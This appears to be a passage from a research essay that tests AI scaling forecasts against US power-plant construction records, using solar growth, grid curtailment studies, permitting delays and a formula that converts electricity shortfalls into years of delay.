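The IEA says its scenarios describe where current policies lead and are not predictions. That fairly answers the charge of bad forecasting, but it doesn't justify using today's record as a ceiling on future build-outs. Even the agency's most progressive scenarios greatly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025).

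The errors were a factor of at least ten over five years or more, and a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 over one year. This matters because the AGI forecasts mostly cover the next one to four years.

Solar's growth also gives a rough idea of how quickly a record can rise. The world installed 50 GW in 2015 and 511 GW in 2025, so yearly installations grew by an average of 26 percent and doubled every three years. Suppose all American power construction grew at that rate, starting from the plants built in 2025, which should supply about 12 GW on average. It would take 5.7 years, until around the end of 2030, to reach the 45 GW a year that Aschenbrenner's cluster needs in 2029 and 2030. If the United States hosted 70 to 80 percent of all the AI in his forecast, it would need another five years to reach the necessary pace.

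That is a generous assumption, because solar panels are unusually easy to scale up. A factory makes millions of identical panels, and a developer can install them in almost any quantity. Plans for other construction have often been too ambitious, including American developers' plans for 2025. Proposed projects totaling 266 GW fell through that year, the analyst Michael Thomas told Canary Media, though many were speculative to begin with.

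Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) supports treating the limit on construction as fairly rigid until 2030. In its model, higher demand from data centers leads to almost no additional power plants by then because there isn't time to build them, but it does lead to more by 2035. The limit on construction doesn't fully limit the electricity supply, however. The extra data centers still get electricity in 2030, largely because existing gas and coal plants run more hours and meet 55 to 85 percent of the additional demand.

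### How much of China's pace the United States could copy

The United States can use the same technology that China used to set its records. It can buy solar panels, and American engineers know how to build wind farms and gas plants. But it lacks the industry and political arrangements that made China's records possible.

Patel and Dean write that China is the largest manufacturer of solar panels, high-voltage transformers and switchgear, and that the United States assembles only about 20 GW of panels a year. China's state grid company can also plan new power lines together with the companies building data centers. Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology who toured the country's AI hubs, found that people there treated energy availability as a given.

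In the United States, utilities, regional grid operators, state regulators and federal agencies can each delay a project. Canary Media reports that federal officials canceled final approval for a 6.2 GW solar farm in Nevada, which would have been the country's largest. The Information reported that PJM, the grid operator for the busiest computing region, considered 12 proposals for handling growth in demand and approved none.

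The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the country is technically able to build the gas wells, pipelines and power plants that AI needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. If so, a government that cared enough could remove many of them, which means the gap between the two countries is partly a matter of choice. I would not expect a government to do this quickly, and doing it wouldn't produce more turbines.

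Finding enough workers would be harder. OpenAI's 1.2 GW data center in Abilene has over 5,000 people building it. Patel and Dean scaled this up to 417,000 people for 100 GW of data centers, though crews would surely become more efficient, and the same workers could build several sites in turn. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Solar farms would need many more people. Patel and Dean estimated that it could take 30,000 workers to lay out the panels and batteries for one 1 GW data center, or a few thousand with a simpler design that doesn't tilt the panels to follow the sun.

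AI companies can also build abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP) mentions a US-owned firm that proposed a 5 GW campus in Brazil for AI work that the United States couldn't power. A forecast that exceeds the American record could come true this way if it doesn't require all the chips to be in America. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires the chips to be in America or a close ally.

### Epoch AI's case that power is a weak constraint

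In the December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky's guide for the same group, published seven months later, concludes that American power supply will "probably" keep up with data centers.

Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power. It can install gas turbines on site, as xAI did for a 0.14 GW data center it brought online in 122 days. It can add solar panels and batteries, although today's batteries run out after a few hours. It can also agree to use less power when demand on the grid is highest. An earlier study by Epoch AI estimated that a training run spread across the United States could get 2 to 45 GW from the expected supply, and that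 a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more.

Patel and Dean estimated that power generation makes up about 7 percent of a data center's cost. They calculated that if AI companies paid double for turbines, the extra $100 billion for 100 GW would equal 20 years of the turbine makers' capital spending. That could be enough to persuade the turbine makers to risk another expansion.

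Delaying a data center can cost more than building a power plant for it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that each quarter of delay to a 1 GW data center loses about $10 billion in revenue (Liu 2026, *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*). A 1 GW gas plant costs $2 billion to $3 billion. Huang sells the chips, and his figure looks high. Patel and Dean estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track for about $20 billion of revenue in 2025 with access to around 3 GW, which works out to $1.7 billion per gigawatt each quarter. Even at that rate, two quarters of delay would lose about as much revenue as the gas plant costs.

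This table shows how much power each source could provide. The curtailment figures come from a Duke University study, which Ostrovsky, Patel and Dean, and Mother Jones (2025) all describe. The other figures come from CSIS.

| Source | Possible supply | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centers cut their yearly use by 0.25%, at peak times | 76 GW | Operators have to shut down chips or use backup power |
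| Data centers cut it by 0.5% | nearly 100 GW | The same, for longer |
| New gas plants by 2030 | nearly 30 GW (EIA) to over 70 GW (S&P) | Turbines take years to arrive |
| Coal plants kept open | 70–100 GW that analysts had expected to close by 2035 | Prevents a loss, and the plants are old |
| Nuclear restarts and upgrades | about 5 GW | Other closed reactors are too far gone to restart |

Curtailment, shown in the first two rows, is by far the fastest option on paper. Grid operators plan for a few hours of extreme demand each year, so many plants and power lines have spare capacity the rest of the time. If data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, equal to 22 hours at full load, they could use 76 GW without new power plants. The interruptions would typically last less than three hours. Anthropic expected American AI to need less than that, 50 GW, by 2028.

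The Duke estimate is compatible with CSIS's finding that the national grid has effectively no spare capacity, because CSIS looked at the peak and the Duke researchers looked at the other hours. The remaining disagreement is about whether data centers will switch off when the grid needs them to. Ostrovsky acknowledged that if it were easy, they would already be doing it. Chips that cost tens of billions of dollars lose value quickly, but losing 22 hours of work a year is better than waiting years for a connection, so I expect at least some companies to agree to switch off.

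It would help only once. Patel and Dean thought that 76 GW would cover growth from 2026 to 2028 if AI grows quickly. The chip sales described earlier give a similar answer. If the United States hosts 70 to 80 percent of the world's AI chips, the maximum demand of those American chips rises 76 GW above its late-2025 level by the middle of 2028. After that, someone has to build more power plants. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) extended a forecast of 50 GW for American AI in 2030 at the same growth rate and got 500 GW for 2035. The last year of that growth would add about 185 GW, more than eight times the average power of the plants the United States built in 2002.

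### Waits, permits and stalled projects

In 2025, CSIS called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing power. Developers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, were then waiting up to seven years for power. CSIS also wrote that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had. According to the infrastructure investor Stonepeak, Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders that it couldn't fulfill because of power constraints. Stonepeak makes money from infrastructure projects, so it has a reason to stress the shortage.

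Part of the problem is delivering electricity where customers need it. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that debates about gas, solar and nuclear power distract from this more basic task. Transformers have been so hard to get that an OpenAI manager told The Information the company had almost considered assembling its own. A record of power plant construction doesn't include these delivery problems, so the build-out a forecast assumes could be well within the record and still run late.

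Liu's article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua describes how these problems affected projects in 2026. In September, Oracle sent the developer of a large data center in New Mexico a force majeure notice, a warning that events outside Oracle's control might prevent it from meeting a contract. A regulator had blocked the permit for the site's gas pipeline. If the data center isn't running on schedule in 2028, Oracle will postpone its payments. The site is probably OpenAI's Stargate data center in New Mexico, one of the five largest that Epoch AI expects by 2028.

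Some companies have turned to engines from retired airliners because they can't get ordinary turbines. In Mississippi, xAI has installed eight generators made from such engines. An analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy said the priority is to get power quickly, regardless of cost or efficiency, and a data center with converted engines can be running in two years. This fits Epoch AI's argument that AI companies will pay almost anything for electricity, but it also shows how few ordinary turbines are available to buy.

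Mills (2026) reports in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that Goldman Sachs now warns that the grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. Morgan Stanley analysts expect American data centers to need 97 GW by 2028 and the grid to fall 70 GW short, Liu reports. On-site gas plants, fuel cells and nuclear power would reduce the gap to 33 GW. The 97 GW is presumably growth rather than total demand, since otherwise the grid would supply only 27 GW in 2028, less than American data centers already use.

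So far, the shortage has slowed AI's growth without stopping it. The record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and developers added more American data center capacity in 2025 than in 2024. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected American AI to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027 (*What you need to know about AI data centers*). Chips sold by the end of 2025 would already have needed 21 to 24 GW in the United States, although some had not yet been installed. I think Epoch AI is right that a determined buyer can get power, and CSIS is right that it often takes years, so when a forecast exceeds the record, it is useful to ask how late it will be.

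### Turning a shortfall into a delay

Suppose a forecast needs F gigawatts on a certain date, but only S gigawatts are available by then. If supply keeps growing by a factor of g each year, it reaches S × g^t after t more years. Setting that equal to F gives the delay:

years = ln(F / S) / ln(g)

F / S is the shortfall factor. For example, Aschenbrenner expected a 10 GW cluster in 2028, and the largest site that Epoch AI expects that year has 2.26 GW, so the shortfall factor is 10 / 2.26 = 4.4. The clusters in his forecast grow by a factor of 3.2 each year, so this shortfall is only about 1.3 years of growth.

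The answer depends on the growth rate, and the right one to use is the rate at which supply will really grow:

| Growth rate | Yearly factor | Delay for the 10 GW cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | 3.2 | 1.3 years |
| Largest site, measured since mid-2024 | 2.3 | 1.8 years |
| Largest site, from known plans to spring 2028 | 1.7 | 2.9 years |

With Aschenbrenner's growth rate, the formula gives how far behind his curve the site is in 2028. The other two rows are estimates of when someone will have a 10 GW site. Aschenbrenner's figure also includes cooling. Counting cooling for the planned site too raises it to about 2.9 GW and shortens the delay at the measured rate to about 1.5 years.

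A small difference in growth rate shifts the date of the 100 GW cluster by years. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it reaches 100 GW around the end of 2031, about a year after Aschenbrenner's date. At the slower rate in the last row, it gets there around 2035.

The formula assumes that supply grows by a constant percentage, so it underestimates the delay if the building record really is a ceiling. In that case, supply grows by a fixed number of gigawatts a year, and the delay is the missing power divided by that number. Suppose the United States had a 10 GW cluster at the end of 2028 and then gave it all the power from new plants, at the record pace of 22 GW a year. The cluster would have 54 GW by the end of 2030 and need another 46 / 22 = 2.1 years to reach 100 GW. If its supply instead grew 2.3-fold a year, closing the same gap would take about nine months.

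By the same formula, the delay in Morgan Stanley's forecast depends heavily on on-site power. American data centers had about 47 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, so adding 97 GW by the end of 2028 would bring them to 144 GW. With a shortfall of 33 GW, they would grow by 33 percent a year to 111 GW, and at that rate they would reach 144 GW 11 months late. Without the on-site power, they would grow by 16 percent a year to only 74 GW, and the delay would be more than four years.

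### Computing power, algorithms and robots

A delay in electricity doesn't always delay the AI. With more efficient chips, Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster might need only about 30 GW, and the largest site will pass that level in the second half of 2030 if its power capacity keeps doubling every ten months. He also thought a cluster a tenth as large would probably be enough for AGI.

AI 2027's claims about capabilities depend even less on power plants, because they rest largely on better algorithms. In the scenario, AI systems take over OpenBrain's research in 2027, and by the autumn they make algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast as people would alone. Better algorithms get more out of chips that already have electricity. OpenBrain needs only about 10 GW by the end of 2027, and OpenAI expects to have at least that much that year. If there isn't enough power for everyone, the leading company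 can outbid the others for it.

The scenario's AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and computing power for experiments is the main limit on their work. If OpenBrain got only half the power it expected and its research slowed to half speed, going from AI that codes better than any human to superintelligence would take about 18 months, instead of about nine in the scenario. The delay would probably be shorter, because AI companies use only about a third of their computing power for experiments, and OpenBrain could shift more to them by training smaller models or serving fewer customers.

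A robot economy has no such reserve, because making metal and machines takes most of its energy, however good its algorithms are. A shortage of power therefore lowers the growth rate, and the delay gets longer with every doubling. Six doublings take 3.8 years at the scenario's pace of 7.6 months each, but nine years if solar power limits the economy to doubling every 18 months, as in Binder's estimate.

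The record of past build-outs is weakest as evidence about construction after AGI arrives, because robots would do the building instead of the people who set the record. That objection doesn't apply to the electricity needed to develop AGI, which has to come from plants that people build, with turbines they have mostly already ordered.
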